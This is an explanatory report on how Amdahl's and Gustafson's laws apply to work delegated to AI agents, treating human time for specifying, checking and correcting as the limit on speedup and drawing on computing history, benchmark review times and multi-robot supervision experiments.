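# Amdahl's law and human checkpoints in work delegated to AI agents

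## Amdahl's law and the human steps in delegated work

Amdahl's law is a rule from computing for how much sooner a job can finish when more processors work on it. Extra processors shorten only the parts of the job that can run at the same time, so the parts that must run one after another limit the speedup. The law is named after Gene Amdahl, the IBM engineer behind the System/360 family of computers, who made the argument at a conference in 1967. Since 2025, engineers and researchers have applied it to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps on their own after receiving instructions. In this use, agents take the place of processors, and the part that cannot be split among them is the time people spend explaining what they want and checking what they get.

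The blogger evnm, in *Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, illustrates the law with a recipe that takes 15 minutes of chopping and 45 of roasting. Ready-cut vegetables reduce the chopping to one minute, a fifteenfold gain, but the meal still takes 46 minutes instead of 60, a saving of 23%. Even with no chopping at all, it would take 45 minutes.

### What Amdahl argued in 1967

In the 1960s, some computer designers wanted to build faster machines by joining many processors together, while others, including Amdahl, expected more from a single fast processor. IBM asked him to compare the two approaches at the Spring Joint Computer Conference in Atlantic City. The rival design, Daniel Slotnick's ILLIAC IV, would use one control unit to drive many arithmetic units at once.

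Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40% of the instructions computers executed in ordinary use went to what he called data management housekeeping, a share that had hardly changed in ten years. Housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so more processors would not speed it up. On a machine devoted to a single purpose, engineers might cut it by half, to 20% of the original load, but he thought a cut to a third, about 13%, highly improbable. If everything else then took no time, the job would run between five and seven times faster, which is the limit Amdahl gave. He concluded that effort put into parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much. He added that real problems in physics have irregular boundaries and uneven interiors, which slow a parallel machine by a further factor of roughly three to ten.

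The formula that now carries his name is not in that paper. The editors who reprinted it in 2007 remarked that it has no equations and only one figure. In *Computer Architecture and Amdahl's Law* (2007), Amdahl recalled working out a formula to estimate the ILLIAC IV's performance, but he had neither published nor kept the figures from the talk, and he never called the formula a law. Amdahl (2013) wrote down the formula as he had presented it. *Gene Amdahl a personal tribute* (2015), a colleague's obituary in HPCwire, reports that the formula was on the slides and credits the name to Willis Ware, who printed it in a report for the RAND research institute three years after the conference. *The Efficiency of Parallel Processing* (1983), an article in the magazine *Los Alamos Science*, fits that account, since it gives the same equation as a model "introduced by Ware". The formula probably goes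 back to the talk, though the evidence for that is Amdahl's memory some forty years later and the word of a colleague who was not there.

By Amdahl's account, nobody in the audience challenged the algebra, but some thought his estimate that at most half of a typical workload could run in parallel was a bit low. Disagreements about agents are about much the same thing, namely how large the indivisible part of the work is and whether it has to stay that large.

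### The formula and its ceiling

Speedup is the time a job takes without extra workers divided by the time it takes with them, for the same result. Write s for the serial fraction, the share of the job's original running time that cannot be divided among workers, and N for the number of workers. Then

S(N) = 1/(s + (1 − s)/N)

If the original running time is 1 and the serial part takes s of it, the remaining 1 − s can be split evenly among N workers, so the new running time is s + (1 − s)/N. The speedup is 1 divided by this time. As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the speedup approaches a ceiling of 1/s. A 100-hour job with one indivisible hour, the example in Surfing Complexity's *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you*, has a ceiling of 100.

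Jobs that people hand to agents usually include more than one hour of work that a person has to do, whatever the agents do. Suppose a job would take a person 100 hours, and that 10 of those hours need a person while agents can share the other 90. For simplicity, suppose also that an agent works at the same pace as the person.

| Agents | Human time | Agents' work, shared out | Job finishes after | Speedup |
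|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 hours | 90 hours | 100 hours | 1 |
| 10 | 10 hours | 9 hours | 19 hours | 5.3 |
| 100 | 10 hours | 0.9 hours | 10.9 hours | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 hours | 0.09 hours | 10.09 hours | 9.9 |

No number of agents makes the job more than ten times faster. Going from one agent to ten saves 81 hours, and going from ten to a hundred saves about eight. A manager who already has a hundred agents would save less than half an hour by doubling them, but five hours by halving the human time.

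### What counts as human time

Human time (H) is the hours people spend specifying, checking and correcting delegated work. Specifying means telling the agent what the result should be. Checking means finding out whether the agent's output is right, and correcting means repairing it, by hand or by sending it back with better instructions. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, also lists decomposition, which means breaking a job into pieces that an agent can handle. For convenience, this report counts decomposition as part of specifying.

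Some of the human hours in a delegated job fall partway through it, rather than at the start or end. A checkpoint is a point where work waits for a person to specify, approve, check or correct something. *Amdahl's law for AI agents* (Mathews, 2026) gives examples from software companies. An agent may need to know which of two dashboards the user meant, or whether an unhappy customer should get a refund or a credit. It may also deliver something technically correct that feels wrong to the person who asked for it.

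Checkpoints in the middle of a job exist because errors accumulate. Liang calculates that an agent with a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, completes 100 steps without a mistake in only 36.6% of attempts. By the same arithmetic, if the person in charge wants at least an 80% chance that each stretch of work is free of mistakes, they need to check it about every 22 steps.

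Waiting is harder to classify. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value of AI output per unit of energy, counts an expert's time with AI as setup, prompting, monitoring, review and correction, including any waits for the AI's output. This is sensible if the expert sits and watches, but the waits have to stay out of H in a formula that already has a term for the agents' running time, or the same minutes are counted twice. Other delays involve no human judgment but still do not shrink when more agents are added. Liang names laboratory experiments, clinical trials and regulatory approval, and leaves them out of the model. When a job includes them, the ceiling on speedup is lower than human time alone would suggest.

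### The law restated in hours

Amdahl's law is easy to misapply when it is stated in fractions. The serial fraction is a share of the *original* running time, but anyone who observes a team already working with agents sees shares of the *new* running time. With ten agents, the job in the table takes 19 hours, and people account for ten of them, or 53%. Putting 53% into the formula gives a maximum speedup of 1.9 for a job that is already running 5.3 times faster. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, Shi (1996) blamed this confusion for nearly three decades of needless argument among computer scientists and recommended writing the law in processing times.

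Mathews puts the greatest possible speedup at one divided by the fraction of the workflow that needs human judgment, so a workflow that is 40% human judgment can become at most 2.5 times as fast. This bound is correct only if the fraction is measured before agents are introduced, because the human share of the total time rises as agents get faster, even when people spend no more time on their part. In an example from the same post, a person spends 30 minutes reviewing research that took an agent two hours, so the review is a fifth of the total time. If the research takes only 30 seconds, the same review is 98% of the total.

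In hours, the law for delegated work is

S = T/(H + A/N)

where T is the time a person would need to do the whole job alone, H is the human time when agents do part of it, A is the total working time the job takes from agents, and N is the number of agents sharing that work. The ceiling is T/H. For the 100-hour job, T is 100, H is 10 and A is 90, and the results are those in the table.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives an equivalent limit for one person with an AI assistant and applies it to GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of tasks taken from professional work in 44 occupations. On average, an expert takes 404 minutes to complete one of the benchmark's public tasks without help and 109 minutes to review an AI's attempt. Even if the AI answered instantly and never made a mistake, an expert who reviewed every answer would be only about 3.7 times faster (404/109).

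Mistakes lower the speedup further. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, modelled an expert who reviews the output and redoes the task if the output is unsatisfactory. GPT-5, a 2025 model, took about 4.5 minutes a task and beat the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert has to fully redo the other 61% of tasks, H comes to 109 minutes of review plus an average of 246 minutes of redoing, and the speedup is 1.12. OpenAI had announced that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, but Lijo points out that this figure covers only the model's time. The 109 minutes are the time graders took to compare pieces of work, which may differ from the time a working professional takes to approve one. Newer models fail less often than GPT-5 did, which brings the speedup closer to 3.7, but only faster or less frequent review can raise it above that.

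### Human time that delegation creates

In the 100-hour job, H + A equals T because delegation moved 90 hours of work from the person to the agents and added none. Amdahl's argument also treated the total work as fixed, since the housekeeping was part of the program however many processors ran it. But delegation itself creates much of H. The person has to write instructions and work out what the agents' draft does before trusting it, which someone doing the job alone would not need to do. H + A can therefore easily exceed T.

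A person could finish a hypothetical job alone in ten hours. Delegating it takes seven hours of human time plus five hours of work from one agent, for a total of 12 hours and a speedup of 0.83. If two agents split the five hours of work, the total falls to 9.5 hours, half an hour less than working alone. With ten agents it falls to 7.5 hours. The speedup can never exceed 10/7, or 1.43, however many agents share the work. If the human time were 11 hours, delegation would be slower than working alone with any number of agents. Researchers have measured slowdowns of this kind among experienced programmers.

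Delegation can still be worthwhile when the speedup is below 1, because the formula measures the time to finish the job rather than the hours a person works. The person in this example works seven hours instead of ten, which leaves three hours for something else if the agent can work unattended.

Computing has a weaker version of the same effect. *The Efficiency of Parallel Processing* criticised the standard formula for assuming that a parallel machine executes the same instructions as a single processor, when the processors also have to synchronise and communicate. The article added a term for this extra work, which usually grows with the number of processors. If it keeps growing, speedup reaches a maximum and then declines. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds an efficiency factor for the effort of coordinating agents, and whenever that factor is below 1, the speedup is lower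 than Amdahl's law predicts. The term A/N assumes that work splits evenly and without extra work, so T/(H + A/N) is best read as an upper bound.

### Four assumptions

The ceiling holds only if the job and its serial fraction are fixed, one person at a time does the human part, and the result is as good as it would have been without agents. Each of these conditions is open to dispute.

The two running times are comparable only if the job is fixed. According to Shi, both runs must perform the same number of steps on the same input, a prerequisite that is often neglected. Delegation already relaxes the requirement of equal steps, since H and A need not add up to T, but the finished product must still be the same. People with more capacity may prefer a larger product, as the computer scientist John Gustafson observed of supercomputer users in 1988.

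Amdahl could justify treating his serial fraction as fixed because his housekeeping figures had been nearly constant for ten years. No comparable data exist for agents. Mathews expects better models to need less clarification and checking, and written specifications and automated tests to remove many of the remaining interruptions. People would still handle matters of taste and new kinds of decisions. If so, human steps would still limit the speedup at any given time, but that limit would rise as fewer of them were needed.

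The restated formula divides A by N but leaves H undivided, as if a single person had to do all the specifying and checking in sequence. When Amdahl heard that someone at Los Alamos had disproved his law with a network of complete computers, he replied that the law merely described the ILLIAC IV, which had only one instruction unit. A company with twenty reviewers might be more like the network than the ILLIAC IV, depending on how much the reviewers need to consult one another.

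The requirement that the work be of equal quality is the easiest condition to break without noticing. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same model to write a one-page brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Measured by time alone, their speedups are 2.6 and 15, but the second brief still contains both wrong figures, and someone else will have to spend time finding and fixing them.

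## The case that human time limits what more agents can add

Software engineers who run several coding agents at once have made the most direct case for this limit. They can start another agent with a sentence or two, but checking its work can take much longer, and often only one person can do it.

Mathews puts the maximum speedup from adding agents at one divided by the fraction of the work that humans do. Mathews expects better models to raise this limit only up to a point, because matters of taste and unfamiliar decisions will take up a growing share of the remaining human time, and better models do little to shorten them. The post supports this forecast with examples from software projects rather than measurements.

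Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, compares the developer to the global interpreter lock in the programming language Python. A Python program can start many threads, or parallel lines of execution, but a thread needs the lock to run Python code, and only one thread can hold it at a time. Agents can likewise all work at once until their output needs someone who understands the whole system, or until two of them have changed the same code in conflicting ways, and then they all wait for the same person. Osmani concludes that developers should run no more agents than they can properly review, which for most is a low single-digit number, even though the tools can start twenty.

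Switching between agents takes time too. A processor changes tasks in microseconds, while a developer needs minutes to recall what an agent was doing and never recalls it perfectly. Osmani therefore reviews several agents' work in one sitting, and does not run strange bugs or design decisions in parallel. Developers who take on more than they can review start to skim, or accept code without forming an opinion of it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a similar strain, with agents producing long, dense records of their work so quickly that users often can't follow them. Output can keep rising while review becomes less thorough, so a count of finished tasks would not reveal the problem.

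Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, argues that responsibility sets the limit as well as attention. In *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), Ronacher points to the open-source project OpenClaw, which had more than 2,500 open pull requests (proposed changes to its code). With a backlog that long, some changes can no longer be merged because the rest of the code has changed. Ronacher accepts that machines will review machine-written code, and that anything a person sees will already have passed the best machine review available. But in Ronacher's view a machine cannot be accountable, so a person still has to understand what it produced.

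Ronacher does not think review is the final bottleneck, despite the essay's title. Ronacher recalls that individual weavers stopped being responsible for bad cloth once the factory as a whole took on that responsibility, and thinks software companies might move responsibility upwards in the same way, though it is not clear how. Accountability is therefore a less fixed limit than it first appears. Managers already answer for work they have not read in full. How much of the work a responsible person must read depends on customers, courts and employers, who may require much more reading for a pacemaker than for a game.

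### One job sooner, or more jobs a day

Mathews and Osmani both cite Amdahl's law, which limits how much sooner one job can finish, but that is only one of two limits. In an example from *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which deals with agents in chip design, generating a candidate design 20 times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235, because that stage took 20% of the time. Even that gain can disappear, since real projects are not a single sequence of steps. If a design already had to wait for Thursday's review meeting, producing it faster saves no time.

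Human time is only one limit on how much extra agents can speed up a single job. Teams of agents fall short of the Amdahl bound even when they never have to wait for a person. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) timed teams of language models on tasks that differed in how easily they could be split. Tasks made of independent pieces gained the most from larger teams, but their speedup was significantly below the bound. Tasks whose steps depended heavily on one another gained almost nothing.

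Osmani's claim is about how much work gets finished in a day, so each agent can have its own task rather than share one with other agents. Suppose each task takes h hours of a person's time and a hours of an agent's time. The person's review capacity is then at most 1/h tasks per hour, however many agents there are. While one agent works for a hours, the person can attend to a/h others, so about 1 + a/h agents are enough to keep the person fully occupied. If each task takes 15 minutes of human time and 60 minutes of agent time, the limit is four tasks an hour. Five agents are enough to reach it, with one agent's task in front of the person while the other four agents work.

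Suppose the person would need 75 minutes to do such a task alone. Five agents working on separate tasks raise output fivefold, from 0.8 tasks an hour to four, but each task still takes 75 minutes to finish. If the five agents share one task instead, and it splits perfectly, it takes 27 minutes, which is 2.8 times faster. The maximum gain is fivefold in both cases (75/15). Five agents are enough to reach it for output, but adding agents to a single task only brings the speedup closer to fivefold without ever reaching it.

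If every task took exactly the same time, a sixth agent with its own task would only lengthen the queue. In practice, times vary. Three agents may finish together, and then none may finish for half an hour. The table compares perfectly regular times with times that vary randomly around the same averages, using the exponential distribution that is standard in queueing theory.

| Agents | Tasks per hour, regular times | Tasks per hour, random times | Minutes per task, regular times | Minutes per task, random times |
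|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 75 | 75 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 75 | 82 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 75 | 94 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 90 | 102 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 120 | 124 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 150 | 151 |

When times vary randomly, the sixth agent adds about a third of a task per hour, because the person spends less time with nothing to review. It also makes every task take longer to finish. With ten agents, tasks take twice as long as with one, and output is still no higher than four tasks an hour.

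Mathews gives more alarming figures for the queue, taken from Donald Reinertsen's book *The Principles of Product Development Flow*. A reviewer who is busy 80% of the time has a queue four times as long as one who is busy half the time. At 90% the queue is nine times as long, and at 95% nineteen times. These figures are right when work keeps arriving however long the queue is, as at OpenClaw, where outsiders send in changes. But an agent that stops until someone reviews its work cannot add to the queue in the meantime, so ten such agents never have more than ten tasks waiting. The backlog grows without limit only if someone keeps handing out new tasks before dealing with the old ones.

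The faster agents work, the fewer a person can keep busy. If the agent's part took six minutes instead of 60, the formula would give only 1.4 agents, yet a single agent would already produce almost three tasks an hour. The number of agents someone runs is therefore a poor measure of how much they get done. Faster or additional agents bring the person's output closer to the limit of 1/h, but only a smaller h raises that limit.

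The argument holds even if h is small. Mathews mentions a user of Gas Town, a system that runs 20 to 30 agents together, who went from five pull requests in three hours to 36 in four. The rate rose from 1.7 an hour to nine, at a cost of $100 an hour in model use, leaving less than seven minutes of the person's time for each pull request. Seven minutes of careful review may be enough for a small change. But without knowing how many of the 36 changes were sound, we cannot tell whether they needed less review time or were reviewed too quickly.

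The order in which a person attends to agents also matters. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes two coding agents that have stopped to ask the same person a question. One is building a sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is programming a checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. In the paper's mathematical model, each agent can ask, search old records for the answer, or work on parts of the task that do not depend on it. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time.

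The best question to answer next depends on all the questions waiting, so no rule that scores each agent separately is always optimal. Wang and colleagues devised a rule that estimates how much each pair of tasks delay each other by sharing the same person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules. Some of the human time in h is avoidable because an agent can find certain answers itself. But in the model, an agent with plenty of other work may do better to ask early, since it can keep working while it waits, and this can increase the demands on the person.

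### Experiments with one operator and several robots

Robotics researchers worked out the formula 1 + a/h more than twenty years ago to find how many robots one person could direct. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), called this number fan-out. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction effort (IE) is, in the simplest case, the time the operator needs to deal with the robot. Each robot takes up IE/(IE + NT) of the operator's time, so fan-out is the inverse, (IE + NT)/IE, or 1 + NT/IE.

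Olsen and Goodrich warned that the formula leaves out the rise in interaction effort as the number of robots grows. The operator has to choose which robot to help, take in its situation, decide what it should do and turn that decision into commands. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots. They thought taking in each robot's situation probably did most to limit fan-out, however capable the robots were. Osmani's minutes of recalling what an agent was doing are time spent on this same step. If h grows with the number of agents, output can peak and then fall, rather than level off as it does in the table.

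Making an agent more independent does not always save human time. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic and then works alone for a long time. Writing the instructions could take so much effort that the operator ends up with less free time than before. The same trade-off arises when someone writes a ten-page specification for an agent to do an hour's work.

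Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), tested the idea on simulated robots searching a maze. In each set of races, eight people competed for cash prizes, with 18 robots apiece and ten targets to find. The simplest robots stopped at any obstacle, a second type bounced off obstacles and kept going, and a third planned a route around whatever it could sense nearby. On average, people kept 1.46 simple robots, 2.94 bouncing robots or 5.11 planning robots active at once. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the figures rose to 1.84, 3.36 and 9.09. People ran more robots at once when the robots could do more alone, as the formula predicts.

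The researchers could not time the interactions directly, because most of the work happens in the operator's head. They estimated the effort by dividing the average time a robot stayed active by the fan-out, then checked whether the estimate was the same for all three types of robot, as it should be if people use the same controls for each. In both sets of mazes, the differences were not statistically significant. A smaller display, which forced people to scroll, raised the estimated effort by 25% to 46%, and fan-out for the planning robots fell from 5.11 to 3.97. But on that display the estimate was higher for the simple robots than for the other two types, so the formula was less reliable when people could barely keep one robot going.

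In another test, the bouncing robots moved five times as fast. They ran into trouble sooner, and the number that people kept active fell from 4.44 to 1.62. Multiplying the number of active robots by their speed suggests that together they covered only about 80% more ground in the same time. Faster AI agents would likewise need attention sooner, so a reviewer working at the same pace could keep fewer of them active.

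Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, measured what happens when people have more robots than they can handle. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to carry objects out of a maze. To pick up each object, the operator had to find a city on a map, a task that stood in for identifying something in a robot's video. Teams of six collected more objects than smaller teams, but teams of eight collected no more than teams of six. The larger teams also left more robots stranded in the maze when time ran out. Considering both measures, teams of four to six robots did best.

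In the teams of eight, each robot spent about half its time waiting for the operator. The average times reported imply that operators got through about 2.4 interactions a minute with two robots, 3.0 with four, 3.4 with six and 3.5 with eight. The rate levels off much as it does in the table for agents with random times. The average interaction also shortened from 18 seconds with two robots to 16 with eight. People who found the cities faster tended to score higher, which fits the argument that the time a person spends on each task sets the limit.

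The formula predicted the best team size poorly, though. Its estimates ranged from 2.45 to 4.32 robots, depending on the size of the team that supplied the measurements. People with only two robots may have gone back to each one before it needed them, which would make its neglect time look short. The formula also doesn't account for robots that wait, although a few spare ones can keep the operator busy.

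Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found an error in the opposite direction, with the two most common versions of the formula overestimating fan-out. They attribute this to neglect time, which mixes up how long a robot can work alone with how long its operator thinks it can. The more these differ, the further actual fan-out falls below what the robots would allow. Olsen and Wood had similarly noticed that their operators often stepped in early because they did not trust a robot to solve its own problems. A developer who keeps checking on a reliable agent reduces a in the same way, and also increases h. The robot experiments are good evidence that output levels off while waiting grows, but weak evidence for any particular number of agents, since an interaction in a maze lasts seconds and reviewing a piece of software may take an hour.

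### Liang's model of human effort

The limit of 1/h applies to tasks that each need a given amount of human time. How the limit changes for a bigger job depends on how much more human time that job needs. A project ten times the size has a limit five times higher if it needs only twice the human time, but the same limit if it needs ten times the human time. Liang built a model to argue for the second possibility.

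The model treats a job as a sequence of E small decisions. A person working without agents spends one unit of effort on each, so the whole job takes E units. When agents do the work, human effort has four parts:

- **Specifying.** The person has to supply whatever the agent cannot guess. The novelty fraction, written ν, is the share of decisions for which the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. Specifying therefore costs about νE.
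- **Checking.** The person has to inspect at least some constant share of the output, which costs at least c_v E. The constant c_v is smaller if the person trusts the agent more.
- **Correcting.** Errors build up as the agent works, so the person has to step in at regular intervals. This costs c_c E.
- **Decomposing.** Breaking the job into pieces for the agent costs c_d E.

Adding these up gives a total of (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E. Human effort is then proportional to the size of the job, and a better agent only reduces the number in brackets. Effort stays constant as the job grows only if all four terms are zero. Liang's boldest claim is that effort cannot grow at a rate in between, such as with the square root of the job's size. If that is right, the maximum speedup is one divided by the number in brackets, whether the project takes a week or a year.

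The result depends on five assumptions, which Liang labels A1 to A5:

- **A1:** The decisions are roughly independent, and each needs a limited amount of specifying.
- **A2:** Each decision is either novel or routine, and the share of novel ones is constant.
- **A3:** Checking means inspecting the output, so it grows with the amount of output.
- **A4:** The person knows what they want and tells the agent.
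- **A5:** The agent does not learn during the job.

Liang then simulated four combinations of job and agent, with jobs of ten to 5,000 decisions and 50 runs at each size. In the first three, specifying a novel decision takes one unit of effort, checking takes 0.05 units per decision, and correcting a mistake takes two. The agent gets 95% of routine decisions right but only 30% of novel ones, even after the person has specified them. The agent in the fourth combination is more capable. It gets 99% of routine and 70% of novel decisions right and catches 80% of its own mistakes, and checking its work takes only 0.02 units per decision. The simulation counts no effort for decomposing the job.

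The table gives the ratio of human effort to the number of decisions for the largest jobs. Since working alone takes one unit of effort per decision, the maximum speedup is one divided by this ratio.

| Simulated case | Novel decisions | Human effort per decision | Ceiling on speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low novelty | 10% | 0.377 | 2.65 |
| Medium novelty | 30% | 0.841 | 1.19 |
| High novelty | 80% | 1.990 | 0.50 |
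| Medium novelty, more capable agent | 30% | 0.360 | 2.78 |

With 30% novelty, the more capable agent raises the ceiling from 1.19 to 2.78. An agent that made no mistakes and needed no checking could raise it to at most 3.33, because the person would still have to specify three decisions in ten. In the high-novelty case, using the agent takes the person twice as much effort as doing the job alone.

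A separate simulation varied how much of the person's intent the agent could guess, and counted only the effort the person spent specifying and checking. When the agent guessed nothing, the person spent 1.05 units of effort per decision. When it guessed 99% correctly, the person spent 0.06, which limits the speedup to about 17 times. Most of that remaining effort was checking, so better guessing would hardly have reduced it.

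### What the simulations cannot confirm

Liang fitted curves to the results of the four cases and found that human effort grew with the number of decisions raised to a power between 0.999 and 1.004, which is almost exact proportionality. The program adds the same average effort for every decision, so the total has to be proportional to the number of decisions, and the result is not evidence that real work behaves that way. Liang calls the sum "essentially bookkeeping" and states that A1 and A2 build the proportionality into the model.

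The ratios can also be calculated without a simulation. In the medium-novelty case, specifying takes 0.3 units per decision on average and checking takes 0.05. The agent gets 24.5% of decisions wrong, and each error adds two units, which averages 0.49 per decision. The total is 0.84, which matches the simulated figure to two decimal places. The claim that nothing lies between proportional and constant effort also follows without a simulation, because a straight line through the origin either slopes or is flat.

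One of Liang's charts is meant to show how even 1% novelty makes a difference. The formula behind it adds 0.05 units of human effort for checking each decision, novel or not, so effort per decision can never fall below 0.05, and checking alone is enough to make total human effort proportional to the job. This contradicts the paper's claim that without novelty, effort per decision shrinks towards zero as the job grows.

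The low ceilings also depend on how the simulated person uses the agent. The person spends one unit specifying each novel decision, the agent gets 70% of them wrong, and the person spends two more units fixing each mistake. Making the decision personally would have taken one unit in total. If the person kept all the novel decisions and delegated only the routine ones, and each step took as many units as before, the ceilings for low, medium and high novelty would be about 4.3, 2.5 and 1.2. This assumes that people can tell in advance which decisions are novel, which is not always easy. Still, a ceiling of 0.5 is a reason to delegate less of the job, and is weak evidence of the most that agents could add.

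Testing the model on real work would require a measure of novelty that does not depend on the result. Liang cites a randomised trial by the research organisation METR, in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, and attributes the slowdown to the tasks being novel to the AI. If the developers had been faster, the model could have fitted that result too, with the tasks classed as routine. A better test would give people the same agent for jobs of very different sizes and record their hours on each. If human effort is proportional to job size, each hour of delegated work would require the same number of human hours.

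### When the assumptions fail

The ceiling T/H for a particular job requires only that H be the human time the job really takes. The five assumptions support a further claim, that the ceiling stays the same as jobs get larger, and some of them matter more than others.

A1 fails if one instruction settles many decisions. A person who tells an agent to follow the company's existing style may have answered thousands of small questions at once. Liang replies that this reduces specifying by a constant factor, possibly a large one, and that specifying would still grow almost in proportion to the job. Liang doesn't derive this, and concedes that effort might then grow as E raised to a power slightly below one. That concession contradicts the claim that no growth rate is possible between proportional and constant. The difference could also matter in practice. If specifying grew as E to the power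 0.8, a job 100 times larger would need only about 40 times as much specifying.

A2 assumes that every decision is either novel or routine, and that the novel share stays constant as jobs grow. Liang discusses what happens when the first assumption, the less important one, fails. An agent may get some decisions right 70% of the time, but this changes little, because a constant chance of needing a person at each decision still makes human work grow in proportion to the job. The second assumption may well fail for large jobs because they can be repetitive. The fiftieth page of a website often raises fewer new questions than the first. If the novel share falls as jobs grow, the work of specifying no longer grows in proportion to the job. Liang expects the share to fall over the years as agents improve and people write down more of what they know, but the model keeps it fixed within a job.

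If A3 fails because tests or proofs can check the output, human checking may stop growing with the job. Liang accepts that human effort becomes roughly constant for routine work with automatic checks. For novel work, human effort still grows in proportion to the job, though at a smaller ratio, because the agent cannot learn what the person wanted just from a test rejecting a wrong answer.

Liang thinks that if the framework is wrong, the most likely reason is that A5 fails. If an agent learned as it worked, so that the chance of a novel decision was inversely proportional to the number already made, total specifying would grow only with the logarithm of the job's size. A job of 5,000 decisions would then need less than twice as much specifying as one of 100. In March 2026, Liang wrote that no existing system learned in this way. Even if one did, the person would still have to check and correct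 its work, and in the model this would keep total effort proportional to the job's size unless checking and correcting shrank as well.

A4 can fail in two ways. An agent that pursued its own goals would not need anyone to specify them, but Liang leaves that case out of the model. More commonly, people do not know what they want until they see some of it. Liang imagines giving an agent $10,000 and asking for an app that brings in $100,000 a year. The goal can be stated in one sentence and checked with one look at the accounts. But the person may realize only along the way that they would refuse an app that is legally doubtful or one that collapses after six months, so they could not have listed these objections at the start.

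This is the best reason to expect human time to persist, because even a fast agent that made no mistakes would have to show the person something and wait for a reaction. For human effort to stay proportional to the job, though, the number of reactions has to grow as fast as the job does. Liang expects it to grow with the complexity of the work, but offers examples rather than counts. Someone who commissions an app ten times as large may have ten times as many objections, or may have raised most of them by the end of the first month.

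## The case that people will do more work, not the same work sooner

Amdahl's law compares two ways of doing the same job. In 1988 John Gustafson, a computer scientist at Sandia National Laboratories, objected that people who get a more powerful computer rarely run the same job on it and instead give it a bigger one. If people also give agents bigger jobs, the limit on speedup depends on how much human time those jobs need.

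### The results from Sandia

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported that three programs ran 1,021, 1,020 and 1,016 times faster on 1,024 processors than on one. The programs simulated stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. Gustafson put their serial fractions at 0.4% to 0.8%. For fractions of that size, Amdahl's formula gives speedups of only about 110 to 200 on the same machine.

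Gustafson explained that Amdahl's formula assumes a job of fixed size, which is "virtually never the case". Someone who simulates a physical process can choose how fine a grid to use and how many time steps to calculate. With more processors, they usually choose a finer grid and wait about as long as before. Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed and let the job grow with the number of processors.

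In *Development of Parallel Methods For a 1024-Processor Hypercube*, Gustafson, Montry and Benner (1988) measured how much faster 1,024 processors were than one. The speedup was 502 to 637 times when the jobs stayed the same size, and 1,009 to 1,020 times when the jobs grew with the number of processors. Even the lower range was well above the speedup of at least 200 that the computer scientist Alan Karp had challenged researchers to reach on a real scientific application. Much of their success therefore came from using programs with very little serial work, and enlarging the jobs at most about doubled the speedup.

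The speedups for the enlarged jobs are partly hypothetical. The largest wave simulation needed 340 megabytes for its data, and each processor had half a megabyte, so a single processor could not have run it. The researchers instead estimated the speedup from the share of processor time spent on work that a single processor would also have had to do. In their example, a run lasts 10,000 seconds and each processor spends an average of 40 seconds on other work. That makes the run 99.6% efficient, so the speedup on 1,024 processors is about 1,020. One processor with enough memory would have needed almost four months for the same run.

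### One law with two fractions

Scaled speedup is Gustafson's measure, in which the job grows with the number of workers and the time available stays fixed. The formula, which Gustafson credits to a Sandia colleague, E. Barsis, is

Scaled speedup = s' + (1 − s')N

Here s' is the serial share of the running time on the *parallel* machine. If the parallel run takes 1 unit of time, a single processor would need s' for the serial part and N(1 − s') for the rest.

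Amdahl's s is the serial share of the time on a single processor, so the two fractions are related by

s = s'/(s' + (1 − s')N)

Putting this s into Amdahl's formula gives Gustafson's formula, s' + (1 − s')N. Shi gives the example of a ten-second run on ten processors, of which six seconds are serial. One processor would take 6 + 4 × 10 = 46 seconds, so the speedup is 4.6. Amdahl's serial fraction is 6/46, or 13%, and his formula also gives 4.6.

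Shi points out that Sandia's serial fractions of 0.4% to 0.8% were shares of the parallel running time. They equal 0.0004% to 0.0008% of the single-processor time, for which Amdahl's formula gives speedups of 1,020 and 1,016, so the experiments were consistent with his law. Amdahl and Gustafson disagreed over what people hold fixed when they get more processors.

Gustafson's formula can also mislead a reader who raises N without changing s'. People's share of the running time, s', rises with the number of agents, as it did in the 100-hour job, and stays constant only if the agents get more work and the people don't.

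### A week with a hundred agents

Suppose a 40-hour week contains 4 hours of human time and 36 hours of work by one agent. With a hundred agents, the same work would take about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 9.2. If the week stays at 40 hours instead, the agents do 3,600 hours of work, and the scaled speedup is 0.1 + 0.9 × 100, or about 90.

This requires the same 4 hours of human time to cover a hundred times as much agent work. The time a person spends on each hour of an agent's work would fall from nearly seven minutes with one agent to four seconds with a hundred.

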